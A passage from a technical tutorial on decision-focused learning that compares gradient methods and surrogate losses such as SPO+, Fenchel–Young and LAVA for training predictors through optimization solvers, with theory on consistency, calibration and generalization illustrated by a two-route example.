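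Raising g restores the gradient but changes the problem. At g = 10, the solver puts only 55 percent of the traffic on route 1 even when given the true costs, so a perfect prediction has a regret of 0.45. Training would exaggerate the predicted cost difference between the routes until it reached 10. Wilder and colleagues prove that smoothing raises the cost of the solution, measured by the costs given to the solver, by at most g/2 times the squared diameter of the feasible set. For the two routes this bound is g, and the largest actual increase is g/8. They also prove that the smoothed solution is differentiable almost everywhere, but this doesn't rule out a derivative of zero.

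For two routes, the gradient is nonzero only while the predicted costs differ by less than the smoothing parameter g. The predictions (3, 2.5) and (30, 25) lead to the same decision, but the first needs g above 0.5 and the second needs g above 5. Scaling up the predictions leaves regret unchanged but raises the g needed, so a value that works early in training may stop working if the predictions grow.

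Wilder and colleagues tested the method on a matching problem that can be written as a linear program. The models had to pair up scientific papers using only the words in each paper, with a reward for each pair in which one paper cites the other. A two-layer network trained through the smoothed program found 6.15 correct pairs on average, against 3.49 for the same network trained for accuracy and 3.66 for a random forest (a collection of decision trees). The accuracy-trained network had a better prediction score than the one trained through the program. With one layer, the network trained through the program found 2.50 pairs and the accuracy-trained one found 2.99, a difference within the margin of error. Neither did much better than choosing at random, which found 2.45.

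### Surrogate losses with a smoothed solver

The vanishing gradient at small g also affects larger problems. In *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization*, Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues (2025) simulated choosing the best of up to 100 items. The true and predicted values were the same whole numbers, counting up from 1, in two random orders. The gradient of regret was zero whenever the smoothing strength was below 1. This agrees with the two-route rule, because the item with the highest predicted value always led the next by exactly 1. They also cite work by Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt that found zero gradients in problems with nonlinear objectives. The KKT equations allow for this, since a solution held at a corner cannot move, whatever the shape of the objective.

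Mandi and colleagues propose keeping the smoothed solver but replacing regret with a surrogate loss. One of the two they test is a contrastive loss from earlier work by Mulamba and colleagues. If w(ĉ) is the solver's answer and w*(c) the truly best decision, the loss is

```
[ĉ·w*(c) − ĉ·w(ĉ)]  +  [c·w(ĉ) − c·w*(c)]
```

The second bracket is the regret. The first is how much more the truly best decision costs than the solver's choice under the predicted costs, and it changes with ĉ even when the solver's choice does not. In the two-route instance at g = 0.1, the first bracket is 0.5 and the regret is 1, so the loss is 1.5. Improving the prediction from (3, 2.5) to (2.9, 2.5) lowers the loss to 1.4 but leaves the regret at 1. The gradient of the loss is therefore (1, −1) instead of zero, as it would be for the regret.

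Smoothing in turn helps the contrastive loss. With an exact solver, the gradient disappears as soon as the right route has the lower predicted cost, so training can stop at (2.79, 2.8), where a tiny error would reverse the decision. With g = 1, the smoothed solver still splits the traffic almost evenly there, and the gradient keeps pushing the costs apart until they differ by 1. The smoothed loss is not convex in general, although Mandi and colleagues state that it is. With g = 1 and ĉ₂ = 2.5, its slope in ĉ₁ drops from 2 to 1 as ĉ₁ rises past 3.5, whereas the slope of a convex function never falls. Gradient descent still moves in the right direction on both sides of 3.5.

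They compared the losses on synthetic shortest-path, knapsack and facility-location problems, in which a linear model had to predict costs that were nonlinear in the features. Averaged over five runs, both surrogates gave lower test regret than training directly on the smoothed regret, whether the solver was cvxpylayers or DYS-Net, a faster approximate method. DYS-Net avoids the exact solve by repeatedly projecting onto the equality constraints and setting negative entries to zero. In the backward pass, it uses the identity matrix in place of a matrix inverse that is slow to compute. On the larger shortest-path problems, training with the contrastive loss through DYS-Net took a third of the time of training with SPO+ and an exact solver, but gave slightly higher regret.

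The knapsack and facility-location problems require whole-number decisions, which no smoothed program can represent directly, so Mandi and colleagues first drop that requirement. The solver used in training may then load half an item or open a third of a warehouse. They leave open how much this harms the decisions when the relaxed problem is a poor approximation. Other methods avoid the relaxation by treating the original solver as a black box.

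## Training signals for discrete and linear solvers

Any solver that takes linear costs and returns a decision can provide a training signal, even if its internal workings are hidden. In *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers*, Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues (2019) get this signal by running the solver a second time on altered costs.

### Solving again at shifted costs

The solver first receives the prediction ĉ and returns w*(ĉ). The method then needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the decision. When the loss is regret, this gradient is the true cost vector c, because using one more unit of an item adds that item's true cost. The method adds h·c to the prediction, where h is the strength of the shift, solves again and returns

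```
gradient = [ w*(ĉ + h·c) − w*(ĉ) ] / h
```

Adding the true costs c to the predicted costs penalizes options with high true costs, so the new decision never has a higher true cost than the old one. A gradient step then lowers the predicted cost of items that appear only in the new decision and raises it for items that appear only in the old one.

For the two routes, the shifted prediction is (3 + 2h, 2.5 + 3h). The solver switches to route 1 when h exceeds 0.5. Below that, both solves return route 2 and the gradient is zero. At h = 1, the gradient is (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1). A step with a learning rate of 0.3 then moves the prediction to (2.7, 2.8), so the solver now picks route 1, the right route. Vlastelica and colleagues suggest choosing h so that the shift is about as large as the prediction, which here gives h = 2.75/2.5 = 1.1.

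Vlastelica and colleagues prove that this vector is the exact gradient of a continuous function that joins the flat steps of the loss with slopes. The vector does not estimate the true gradient of regret, which is zero almost everywhere. A larger h makes the slopes cover more predictions but makes the function a worse approximation of the loss. They used values of h between about 10 and 20. The method assumes linear costs and an exact solver, and it needs one extra solve per training example. Its gradient is zero whenever the predicted costs lead to the right decision, even if a slight change in them would lead to a wrong one.

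Their main test used 10,000 terrain maps from the game Warcraft II. A network predicted the cost of crossing each tile, and a standard algorithm found the lowest-cost path. The training data contained the correct paths but not the costs. On new maps, the predicted path was optimal 96.0 percent of the time on 12-by-12 grids and 94.0 percent on 30-by-30 grids. A standard image network without a solver scored 23.0 and 0.0 percent, although it fitted the training maps almost perfectly. This is good evidence for putting a solver inside the model, but weaker evidence for this particular gradient, because the baseline had no solver. Every model trained in under two hours on one machine.

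### The slope of the optimal value

Gupta and Huang (2024), in *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients*, arrive at a similar formula by another argument, which also explains its bias. Let V(ĉ) be the lowest cost that the solver can achieve under the prediction. Now move the prediction a small distance t in the direction of the true costs. As long as the decision stays the same, V changes by t times the true cost of that decision, so

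```
V(ĉ) = min over w in S of ĉ·w
slope of V(ĉ + t·c) at t = 0   =   c·w*(ĉ)
```

With the prediction (3, 2.5), V starts at 2.5 and equals 2.5 + 3t until t reaches 0.5. The slope is 3, the true cost of route 2. The quantity that training should lower is therefore the slope of a function that the solver can evaluate. V is continuous, so replacing the slope by a difference between two values of V gives a continuous loss. There are three natural choices:

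```
forward:    [ V(ĉ + h·c) − V(ĉ) ] / h
central:    [ V(ĉ + h·c) − V(ĉ − h·c) ] / (2h)
backward:   [ V(ĉ) − V(ĉ − h·c) ] / h
```

The forward difference is the loss behind black-box differentiation. Because V is a minimum of linear functions, its slope never increases as t grows, so the forward difference underestimates the true cost of a decision and the backward difference overestimates it. Gupta and Huang call the backward and central versions perturbation-gradient losses. The table shows all three at h = 1, with their gradients.

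| Prediction | True cost of route taken | Forward | Central | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2.5) | 3 | 2.5, gradient (1, −1) | 2.75, gradient (0.5, −0.5) | 3, no gradient |
| (2.7, 2.8) | 2 | 2, no gradient | 2.45, gradient (0.5, −0.5) | 2.9, gradient (1, −1) |
| (30, 25) | 3 | 3, no gradient | 3, no gradient | 3, no gradient |

The forward loss gives a gradient when a prediction is slightly wrong but not when it is barely right. The backward loss gives one only in the second case, and the central loss gives half the gradient in both. None of them gives a gradient at (30, 25), where the predictions for the two routes differ by more than h. A model that starts far from a good solution can therefore get stuck, so Gupta and Huang started training from the solution found with the SPO+ loss.

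Their main result is that, even when the model is misspecified, the regret of the predictor that minimizes the backward loss approaches the lowest in its class if h shrinks at a suitable rate as the data grow. The proof requires the predictions to be spread smoothly over the cost space, and it can fail if the model makes the same prediction for every case. The result also concerns the exact minimizer of a nonconvex loss, which can be intractable to find in the worst case. The theory supports a small h, which reduces the bias of the loss, while Vlastelica and colleagues preferred large values, which make it easier to descend. Each gradient takes two solves and requires the full true cost vector of the training example.

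### Averaging decisions over random noise

Berthet, Blondel and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers*, smooth the solver by adding random noise to its input:

```
w_ε(ĉ) = average of w*(ĉ + ε·Z) over random draws of Z
```

The average decision changes smoothly with the prediction, because a small change in ĉ slightly alters how often each decision wins. For the two routes, noise from the Gumbel distribution, a standard choice, gives a simple formula:

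```
share on route 1 = 1 / (1 + e^((ĉ₁ − ĉ₂)/ε))
```

At ε = 1, the prediction (3, 2.5) sends 38 percent of the traffic to route 1, and the gradient of regret is (0.235, −0.235). Unlike with the quadratic smoothing of the previous section, the gradient is never exactly zero, but it can still be too small to use. At (30, 25), for example, it is (0.007, −0.007).

Larger problems have no formula for the average decision, so training estimates it by averaging the solver's answers over random draws of the noise, which can run in parallel. Berthet and colleagues also give an expression for the derivative of the average decision that uses only those answers and the noise. In their survey, Mandi and colleagues warn that these estimates become unstable when ε is small.

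The Fenchel–Young loss avoids this derivative. It compares the average decision with a target decision, usually the one that was truly best, and its gradient with respect to the predicted costs is

```
w*(c) − w_ε(ĉ)
```

For (3, 2.5) at ε = 1, this is (1, 0) − (0.378, 0.622) = (0.622, −0.622). For (30, 25) it is (0.993, −0.993), so the correction is strongest when the prediction is badly wrong. The loss is convex in the predicted costs. With two routes and Gumbel noise, it reduces to ε·ln(1 + e^((ĉ₁ − ĉ₂)/ε)), the loss used in logistic regression. One noisy solve per example is enough for an unbiased gradient, and Berthet and colleagues used a single draw in their version of the Warcraft experiment. *Decision-Focused Learning for Multistage Stochastic Programs* (2026) uses the same loss in a method for scheduling power network repairs.

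Since the loss uses only the best decision, the model can be trained on records of good decisions without recorded costs. But the loss ignores how much worse a wrong decision is than the best one. Suppose route 1 always costs 2, while route 2 costs 1 on 60 percent of days and 6 on the rest, and no feature tells the days apart. The mean costs are (2, 3), so the driver should always take route 1, even though route 2 is better on most days. Berthet and colleagues show that the expected loss depends on the target decisions only through their average, here (0.4, 0.6). The loss is therefore lowest when the model predicts a lower cost for route 2, and more data will not correct this. Training with squared error on the costs would lead to the right route here.

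### Noise combined with a shift, and score-function gradients

Implicit maximum likelihood estimation, introduced by Niepert, Minervini and Franceschi in 2021, combines noise with the shift from black-box differentiation. It adds the same noise to the prediction in both solves:

```
gradient = average over Z of  [ w*(ĉ + ε·Z + h·c) − w*(ĉ + ε·Z) ] / h
```

Each draw requires solving the problem twice. The noise moves some draws close to a border, where a small shift changes the decision. The table gives the results for the prediction (3, 2.5) with Gumbel noise at ε = 1. The exact gradient of the smoothed regret in this case is (0.235, −0.235).

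| h | Draws with a nonzero gradient | Gradient in those draws | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4% | (10, −10) | (0.238, −0.238) |
| 1 | 24% | (1, −1) | (0.245, −0.245) |
| 5 | 61% | (0.2, −0.2) | (0.122, −0.122) |

A small shift h gives a nearly unbiased gradient estimate, but almost every draw is zero. A large shift gives a steady signal, but only about half the right size. *Adaptive Perturbation-Based Gradient Estimation for Discrete Latent Variable Models* (Minervini, Franceschi and Niepert, 2022) adjusts h during training, raising it when the gradients have fewer than a target number of nonzero entries per example, typically one, and lowering it otherwise. The method also replaces the forward difference with a central one.

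Score-function gradients, also known as REINFORCE, need even less information. They use only a score for how well each decision turned out, and they require neither a derivative of the loss nor linear costs. The version in *Preference-Based Gradient Estimation for ML-Guided Approximate Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) draws a noisy decision, subtracts the average noisy decision and multiplies the result by the score. In the two-route instance, with the signs adjusted for costs and ε = 1, a draw of route 2 gives (1.13, −1.13) and a draw of route 1 gives (−1.24, 1.24). The average is again (0.235, −0.235), but the individual draws point in opposite directions and are about five times as large. Scoring decisions by regret instead of cost changes the draws to (0.378, −0.378) and (0, 0), which have the same average and much less noise.

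Minervini and colleagues found that, on a toy problem of choosing one item from 50, implicit maximum likelihood estimation with 1,000 samples came closer to the true gradient than the score function estimator did with 100,000.

### Stored decisions and neighbouring corners

The methods above run the solver at every training step. Storing feasible decisions and comparing the best one with the others in the store takes less computation. The contrastive loss from the previous section can use these stored decisions in place of the solver's latest solution. Berden and colleagues describe a version that runs the solver on only 5 percent of the examples in each pass through the data and adds each new solution to the store. Ranking losses use a similar store, but train the predicted costs to put all the stored decisions in the order of their true costs. This uses more of the cost data, though part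 of the training goes into ordering decisions that nobody would choose. Neither kind of loss accounts for decisions missing from the store. If a third route has the lowest predicted cost but is not stored, the loss does not change.

The solver-free method of Berden and colleagues removes this blind spot for linear programs. It compares the best decision only with its neighbouring corners, which is enough to establish that a corner is optimal. The loss, which they name LAVA, is

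```
sum over neighbours v of w*(c):   max( ĉ·w*(c) − ĉ·v, −0.1 )
```

For the prediction (3, 2.5), the only neighbour of route 1 is route 2, and the loss is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 with gradient (1, −1). The gradient becomes zero once the predicted cost of route 1 is at least 0.1 below that of route 2. When Berden and colleagues removed this stopping point, regret rose from 1.6 to 16.6 percent on random linear programs and from 6.0 to 24.3 percent on shortest paths. The contrastive loss also has no stopping point, so a model can keep lowering the loss by exaggerating differences that are already large enough.

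The method finds the neighbours before training, using the simplex algorithm's moves from corner to corner, so training needs no solver. The table gives the training time in seconds, with the regret as a percentage of the objective value in brackets. Each figure is an average over five runs of a linear model.

| Training loss | Random linear programs | Knapsack with three capacities | Shortest path, 5-by-5 grid |
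|---|---|---|---|
| LAVA | 5.8 (1.6) | 9.8 (8.6) | 13.0 (6.0) |
| Contrastive with store | 8.1 (2.5) | 15.6 (15.9) | 0.6 (15.1) |
| Fenchel–Young, one draw | 105.7 (1.7) | 581.1 (8.2) | 30.4 (5.5) |
| SPO+ | 180.2 (1.5) | 303.3 (8.2) | 18.6 (5.2) |
| Squared error | 0.0 (13.6) | 0.0 (10.3) | 0.0 (14.4) |

LAVA was 18 to 31 times as fast as the two solver-based losses on the random programs, with almost the same regret. The Fenchel–Young loss took close to the experiment's 600-second limit on the knapsack problem, so full training might have taken longer. LAVA's speed advantage mostly disappeared on shortest paths, the smallest problem. More constraints meet at each corner there than are needed to fix its position, and finding the neighbours of such a corner can require examining a huge number of equivalent descriptions of it. Knapsack decisions must be whole numbers, but LAVA used the neighbours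 from the version of the problem that allows fractions. LAVA learns only from the best decision, so it leads to the wrong route in the example where 60 percent of days are cheap.

### Learning the loss itself

Another option is to learn a loss from examples of good and bad predictions. Locally optimized decision losses, as Liu describes them, run the solver on a set of trial predictions for each training example and record the decision loss of each prediction. The method then fits a convex function to each example's results, and the predictor trains on the fitted functions. With 1,000 examples and 100 trial predictions each, this would take 100,000 solves before training and none during it. Efficient global losses replace the separate fits with one model that maps an example's features to the parameters of its loss, so the solver results for one example can help fit the losses of others.

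The solver can be anything that returns a decision, and the objective need not be linear. The bias arises because the fitted function is convex. In the two-route instance, regret is 1 for every prediction that favours route 2, but a convex function that is 0 at a tie and 1 at (3, 2.5) must be at least 10 at (30, 25), because it cannot level off. The fit is therefore good only near the trial predictions, and its quality depends on whether those resemble the errors the model will make.

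### When the model predicts the constraints

All of these methods assume that the feasible set is known, and the usual definition of regret fails without that assumption. Suppose route 1 costs 2 and route 2 costs 3, and route 1 can take only 60 percent of a fleet, but the model predicts 80 percent. The planned split appears to cost 2 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.2 = 2.2, while the best feasible split costs 2.4. The regret is therefore −0.2, and training on it would reward the model for overstating the capacity.

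The loss therefore has to include what happens when a plan turns out to be impossible. Suppose each vehicle turned away from route 1 reaches the destination by route 2 at a cost of 6 instead of 3. Predicting a capacity of 80 percent then has a regret of 0.6, and predicting 40 percent has a regret of 0.2, because underestimating only sends some vehicles by the slightly slower route. If capacity varies from day to day, the best prediction is one that the true capacity exceeds on three days in four. This is the newsvendor problem again, and Liu points out that it can be written with either a nonlinear cost or an uncertain limit in the constraints.

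The gradient is less of a problem when the model predicts capacity, because the planned split changes smoothly with the prediction. But stored past decisions are no longer safe to reuse, since a split that was possible yesterday may be impossible today. The neighbours of the best corner also change with the constraints. Score-function gradients carry over most easily because they need only the final cost of each plan, including any cost of repairing it.

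## What is proved about the SPO+ loss

Several of the faster methods above use the SPO+ loss as a benchmark, and it has the most developed theory of any surrogate for regret. Elmachtoub and Grigas derived it from regret in a few steps, none of which lowers the value, so it is an upper bound on regret.

### From regret to SPO+

Let V(ĉ) again be the lowest cost that any feasible decision has under the prediction ĉ. Every decision w that is optimal for ĉ has ĉ·w = V(ĉ), so subtracting α·ĉ·w and adding α·V(ĉ) changes nothing, whatever the number α:

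```
regret(ĉ, c) = max over w optimal for ĉ of (c − α·ĉ)·w  +  α·V(ĉ) − V(c)
```

The maximum appears because the definition counts the worst of any tied decisions. Now let w range over the whole feasible set S. A maximum over a larger set can only be higher:

```
regret(ĉ, c) ≤ max over w in S of (c − α·ĉ)·w  +  α·V(ĉ) − V(c)
```

This step is an instance of Lagrangian duality, which replaces a constraint with a penalty for violating it. Here the constraint is that w must be optimal under the prediction, and the penalty is α times the amount by which the predicted cost of w exceeds V(ĉ). Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that the bound falls towards the regret as α grows, and that for linear programs it reaches the regret at a finite α. They then fix α at 2 for every training example. This loosens the bound, but α appears only as a multiplier of ĉ, so a model that can scale up its predictions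 can tighten it again.

The bound is still not convex, because V is a minimum of linear functions and therefore concave. The decision w*(c) is feasible, so its predicted cost ĉ·w*(c) is at least V(ĉ). Substituting it gives

```
SPO+(ĉ, c) = max over w in S of (c − 2ĉ)·w  +  2ĉ·w*(c)  −  V(c)
```

The first term is a maximum of functions that are linear in ĉ, the second is linear in ĉ, and the third does not depend on ĉ, so the sum is convex.

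For the prediction (3, 2.5) and true costs (2, 3), c − 2ĉ is (−4, −2). Its maximum over the two routes is −2, so the loss is −2 + 6 − 2 = 2, while the regret is 1. The whole difference comes from the last step, which replaced 2V(ĉ) = 5 with 2ĉ·w*(c) = 6.

### The subgradient and the hinge loss

A subgradient does the work of a gradient for a convex function with kinks. The decision that maximizes (c − 2ĉ)·w is the one that minimizes (2ĉ − c)·w, so a subgradient of the SPO+ loss is

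```
2·( w*(c) − w*(2ĉ − c) )
```

The vector 2ĉ − c equals c + 2(ĉ − c), the true costs plus twice the prediction error. Training thus compares the best decision with the decision that would result if the error were twice as large. Liu proves that doubling the error never lowers the regret.

| Prediction | Regret | SPO+ loss | 2ĉ − c | Subgradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2.5) | 1 | 2 | (4, 2) | (2, −2) |
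| (2.7, 2.8) | 0 | 0.8 | (3.4, 2.6) | (2, −2) |
| (0.5, 6) | 0 | 0 | (−1, 9) | (0, 0) |
| (12, 13) | 0 | 0 | (22, 23) | (0, 0) |
| (30, 25) | 1 | 11 | (58, 47) | (2, −2) |

A step with a learning rate of 0.15 moves the prediction from (3, 2.5) to (2.7, 2.8), which already leads to the right route. The subgradient is still (2, −2) there, and another step gives (2.4, 3.1), where the loss is zero. The subgradient is also (2, −2) at (30, 25), where finite shifts and smoothing gave little or no signal. A drawback is that SPO+, unlike regret, depends on the scale of a wrong prediction.

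Let u = c₂ − c₁ be the true gap between the routes and û = ĉ₂ − ĉ₁ the predicted gap. For two routes the formula reduces to

```
SPO+ = max( 0, |u| − 2·sign(u)·û )
```

The loss reaches zero once the predicted gap has the right sign and at least half the true size. It is a weighted form of the hinge loss, which support vector machines use to train classifiers. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that the correspondence is exact in binary classification, where the "cost" c is a label of −1 or +1 and S is the interval from −1/2 to 1/2. Regret is then 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and SPO+ equals the hinge loss applied to twice the prediction.

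For a linear model and a linear program, minimizing the total SPO+ loss over a training set is one large linear program. It has a separate block of variables and constraints for each training example, so it suits small and medium-sized problems. Subgradient descent is the alternative, and it works with any solver for linear objectives, including solvers for whole-number decisions. The decisions w*(c) can be computed once before training, and each step then needs one solve per example.

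### When minimizing SPO+ also minimizes regret

A surrogate is Fisher consistent if, with unlimited data and a model that can give any prediction for each x, minimizing the surrogate also minimizes regret. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove this for SPO+ under four conditions on S and on the distribution of c given x:

- The distribution has a positive density at every point of the cost space.
- The distribution is centrally symmetric about its mean c̄, so that c − c̄ and c̄ − c have the same distribution.
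- Exactly one decision is optimal under c̄.
- S contains more than one decision.

Under these conditions, the average SPO+ loss has a single minimizer, c̄, which also minimizes average regret. Normally distributed costs satisfy the first two conditions.

The proof uses the fact that the average loss is at its minimum when the average of w*(c) equals the average of w*(2ĉ − c). At ĉ = c̄, the vector 2c̄ − c is the reflection of c through the mean, so it has the same distribution as c by symmetry, and the two averages are equal. The factor of 2 makes the minimizer equal the mean. By the same argument, another factor α would give the minimizer 2c̄/α, which leads to the same decisions.

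The symmetry assumption rules out skewed costs, such as those in the earlier example where route 1 always costs 2 and route 2 costs 1 on 60 percent of days and 6 on the rest. The mean gap is 1, in favour of route 1. The average SPO+ loss is 2.6 at that gap but reaches its minimum of 2 at a predicted gap of −0.5. A model trained on unlimited data would therefore choose route 2, with an average regret of 1.6 instead of 0.6. In general, the SPO+ minimizer for two routes favours the one that is cheaper more often, no matter how large the cost differences are. When costs are symmetric, that route also has the lower mean. Elmachtoub and Grigas give a skewed example on a square where the only minimizer is the prediction (0, 0), which makes all decisions tie.

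A positive density everywhere rules out costs that take only a few values. Without this condition, SPO+ can have many minimizers, and some can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose route 1 always costs 2, and route 2 costs 1 or 5 with equal probability. The costs are symmetric about their mean, but the average SPO+ loss is at its minimum of 2 whenever the predicted gap (route 2's cost minus route 1's) is between −0.5 and 1.5. Training could stop at any of these gaps, and a negative one leads to choosing route 2, which costs more on average.

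The condition that c̄ has a unique optimum excludes exact ties in average cost. If two routes have equal mean costs, the SPO+ minimizer predicts a tie, and regret is then calculated as if the driver took the worse route every day. Predicting a definite preference for either route would give lower regret. The extra regret comes mostly from this tie-breaking rule, since a driver who always took the same one of the two tied routes would lose nothing. The fourth condition excludes only the case where there is no decision to make.

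Squared error does not need the symmetry assumption, because the mean minimizes it for any distribution with finite variance. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore say that consistency gives no reason to prefer either loss, and they rely on experiments to support their claim that SPO+ does better.

### Calibration

Training on finite data only brings the SPO+ loss close to its minimum, and consistency does not bound the regret that remains. A calibration function δ(ε) provides this bound. If a prediction's average loss is within δ(ε) of the lowest possible, its average regret is within ε of the lowest possible. For squared error, the function is ε²/D², where D is the diameter of the feasible set, so excess regret is at most D times the square root of excess squared error.

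Liu and Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, derived such functions for SPO+. (This is Heyuan Liu; the tutorial cited above is by Mo Liu.) For a polyhedron, a set with flat sides and corners like the feasible set of a linear program, their bound has the form

```
δ(ε) ≥ constant · min( ε²/(D·M), ε )
```

where M is a limit on how spread out the costs are.

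The two-route example shows where the square comes from. Suppose the true gap varies normally with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1. A prediction that only just favours the wrong route has an excess regret of 0.1, the mean gap, but an excess SPO+ loss of only about 0.008. In general, when the mean gap m is much smaller than the standard deviation s, the excess regret is m and the excess SPO+ loss is about 0.8·m²/s. Near a tie, then, excess regret is proportional to the error that tips the decision, while excess SPO+ loss is proportional to the square of that error.

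The conditions for calibration are stricter than those for consistency. The density of the costs must be at least a fixed fraction of a normal density centred on the mean, and the mean must not be too large relative to that normal distribution's spread. This excludes costs that cluster tightly around a few values. For example, if route 2 costs close to 1 or close to 5, and both routes have small normal noise, the gap between their costs might cluster around −1 and 3, with a standard deviation of 0.2 around each. The consistency theorem still applies, but a prediction that barely favours route 2 has an excess regret of 1 and an excess SPO+ loss of only about 0.0000003. A data set of realistic size would be unlikely to reveal so small a difference in loss. Liu and Grigas use a similar pair of narrow clusters to prove that symmetry and a positive density are not enough for calibration.

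The constant in the bound can be extremely small. One of its factors is at most 4.46 to the power 1 − d, where d is the number of costs, so with 20 costs that factor is below one in a trillion. A sharper proof may not remove the dependence on the constants, because it matches an upper bound that Liu and Grigas calculate for one family of problems. The factor is also zero for a feasible set with no width in some direction, such as the line segment of the two-route problem, unless one first rewrites that problem with the gap as its only cost. The theorem therefore shows how regret shrinks, but gives little information about its size in a problem with many costs.

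Combining calibration with a bound on how far a trained model's loss is from the minimum shows how fast excess regret shrinks with the number of examples n. Liu and Grigas assume that the class of models contains the true mean E[c | x] and is simple enough for its complexity to shrink like n^(−1/2). The predictor with the lowest SPO+ loss on the training set then has an excess regret at most on the order of n^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. *Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method with Dependent Data* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to time series, where successive observations are not independent, and derives risk bounds for SPO+ on autoregressive data.

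### Why curvature helps

Some feasible sets have curved boundaries instead of corners. For example, an investor might require a portfolio to have a minimum entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads the money. Liu and Grigas study such sets, defined by keeping a smooth and strongly convex function (one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction) below a limit. For these sets, δ(ε) is proportional to ε instead of ε², and the rate improves to n^(−1/2), so halving the bound takes only four times as much data.

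When the possible decisions are the points inside a circle of radius 1, the best decision is the point on the circle directly opposite the cost vector c, and it turns smoothly as c turns. If the prediction is off by a small angle θ, the decision is off by the same angle, and the regret is the length of c times 1 − cos θ, or about θ²/2. An error of 0.1 radians gives a regret of only 0.5 percent of the length of c. Regret here shrinks with the square of the error, as the excess SPO+ loss does, so each is at most a fixed multiple of the other. When the region has corners, by contrast, a tiny error near a tie can move the decision from one corner to another.

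The constant is also much better. For a ball, if the average squared deviation of the costs from their mean is no larger than the squared length of the mean, excess regret is at most eight times excess SPO+ loss in any number of dimensions. But Liu and Grigas assume a stronger symmetry, that the density of the costs depends only on the distance from the mean after a suitable stretching of the axes.

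### From the training set to new cases

*Generalization Bounds in the Predict-then-Optimize Framework* (El Balghiti, Elmachtoub and colleagues, 2019) proves bounds that relate regret on the training set to expected regret on new cases. The bounds hold for every model in the class at once, so they apply whatever loss the analyst used for training. They do not require the class to contain the true mean.

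Their argument for polyhedra treats the predictor and optimizer together as a classifier that assigns each x to one of the K corners of S. The Natarajan dimension measures the flexibility of such a classifier. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class contains two classifiers that disagree everywhere, along with every possible mixture of the two. For linear models with p features and d costs, it is at most d·p. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now a chosen failure probability, every linear model satisfies

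```
expected regret ≤ training regret + 2ω·√( 2·d·p·ln(n·K²) / n ) + ω·√( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )
```

Here ω is the largest possible difference between the costs of the worst and best decisions.

The logarithm is essential because K usually grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A grid of 5 by 5 junctions has 40 road segments and 70 routes from one corner to the opposite one, if routes only go right or down. A 10-by-10 grid has 180 segments and 48,620 routes, but ln(K²) only rises from 8.5 to 21.6. The bound is still very loose. With five features on the small grid, the middle term is about 5ω at 1,000 examples, which is larger than any possible regret, and it falls to 0.1ω only at about 3.8 million. The analysis covers the worst distribution of data, so real problems may need far fewer examples.

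For curved sets, El Balghiti and colleagues use a margin argument to remove the explicit dependence on the number of corners, which would be infinite. The decision changes smoothly with the prediction except near the zero vector. If the feasible set is the unit disk, moving a prediction of length 10 by 0.1 shifts the decision by at most about 0.01, but the same move can turn a prediction of length 0.1 by almost 90 degrees and shift the decision by up to about 1.4. The length of the prediction therefore acts as a degree of confidence. Their margin loss equals regret for predictions longer than a threshold γ and mixes in the largest possible regret for shorter ones. The resulting bound is the average margin loss on the training set plus a term proportional to the complexity of the model class divided by γ. A large γ shrinks the complexity term but counts more predictions as unconfident. The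 bound is useful when the trained model gives mostly long predictions and good decisions.

For a polyhedron, the length of a prediction is not enough, because a long prediction can still lie close to a border between two cones. El Balghiti and colleagues left the extension to polyhedra open. The natural replacement for length is distance to degeneracy, which later work uses to choose which examples to label.

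### Guarantees for later surrogates

Several later losses adapt SPO+ to robust optimization, which plans for the worst case within a set of possible values. *Smart Surrogate Losses for Contextual Stochastic Linear Optimization with Robust Constraints* (2025) proves Fisher consistency for a version with uncertain constraints, under assumptions like the original ones. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) finds that a robust version of SPO+ is Fisher consistent only within a certain range of a parameter γ. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) proves consistency for another robust loss only with high probability and for centred predictions, though the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as the problem grows. The paper lists as an advantage that this loss is convex without a scaling factor, but the advantage is small because SPO+ is convex with any factor.

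Other guarantees concern a different quantity. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) bounds regret by a multiple of the root-mean-square prediction error, plus a multiple of the excess surrogate loss, plus a term for smoothing. Because the bound includes prediction error, it is loose for a model that predicts inaccurately but makes excellent decisions. *Scalable Decision Focused Learning via Online Trainable Surrogates* (2025) proves that its learned loss can approximate regret as closely as desired. The convex fits used in locally optimized decision losses cannot do this. However, a close approximation also has the flat regions and jumps of regret, so this result does not show that training will find a good model.

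### Nonlinear objectives and neural networks

The derivation of SPO+ depends on linear costs, which let the solver treat c − 2ĉ as an ordinary cost vector and make the mean a sufficient prediction. The mean may not be enough if a driver can buy a traffic report each morning before choosing a route. Suppose route 1 costs 2, and route 2 costs 1 or 5 with equal probability. With the report, the average cost is 1.5 instead of 2, so the report is worth buying at a price of 0.3. Calculated from the mean costs (2, 3) alone, the report's value would be zero.

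Uncertain limits in the constraints cause a similar problem. Every linear program has a dual, a companion problem in which the limits become the coefficients of the objective. Liu explains that the SPO+ theory does not apply even to the dual, because the theory assumes a single decision made before the limits are known, whereas the best dual solution depends on their values.

The theorems also assume that the model minimizes the training loss exactly. SPO+ is convex in the predictions and in the coefficients of a linear model, but not in the weights of a neural network with hidden layers. None of the results above guarantees that gradient descent on such a network will get close to the minimum. Gupta and Huang conclude that convexity is often irrelevant in practice, because optimizing a convex surrogate through a neural network is in theory no easier than optimizing a nonconvex one. In tests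 by Liu and Grigas, SPO+ was the best surrogate for networks with 256 hidden units when the data were strongly nonlinear, but their proofs do not explain that result.

### The best model in a misspecified class

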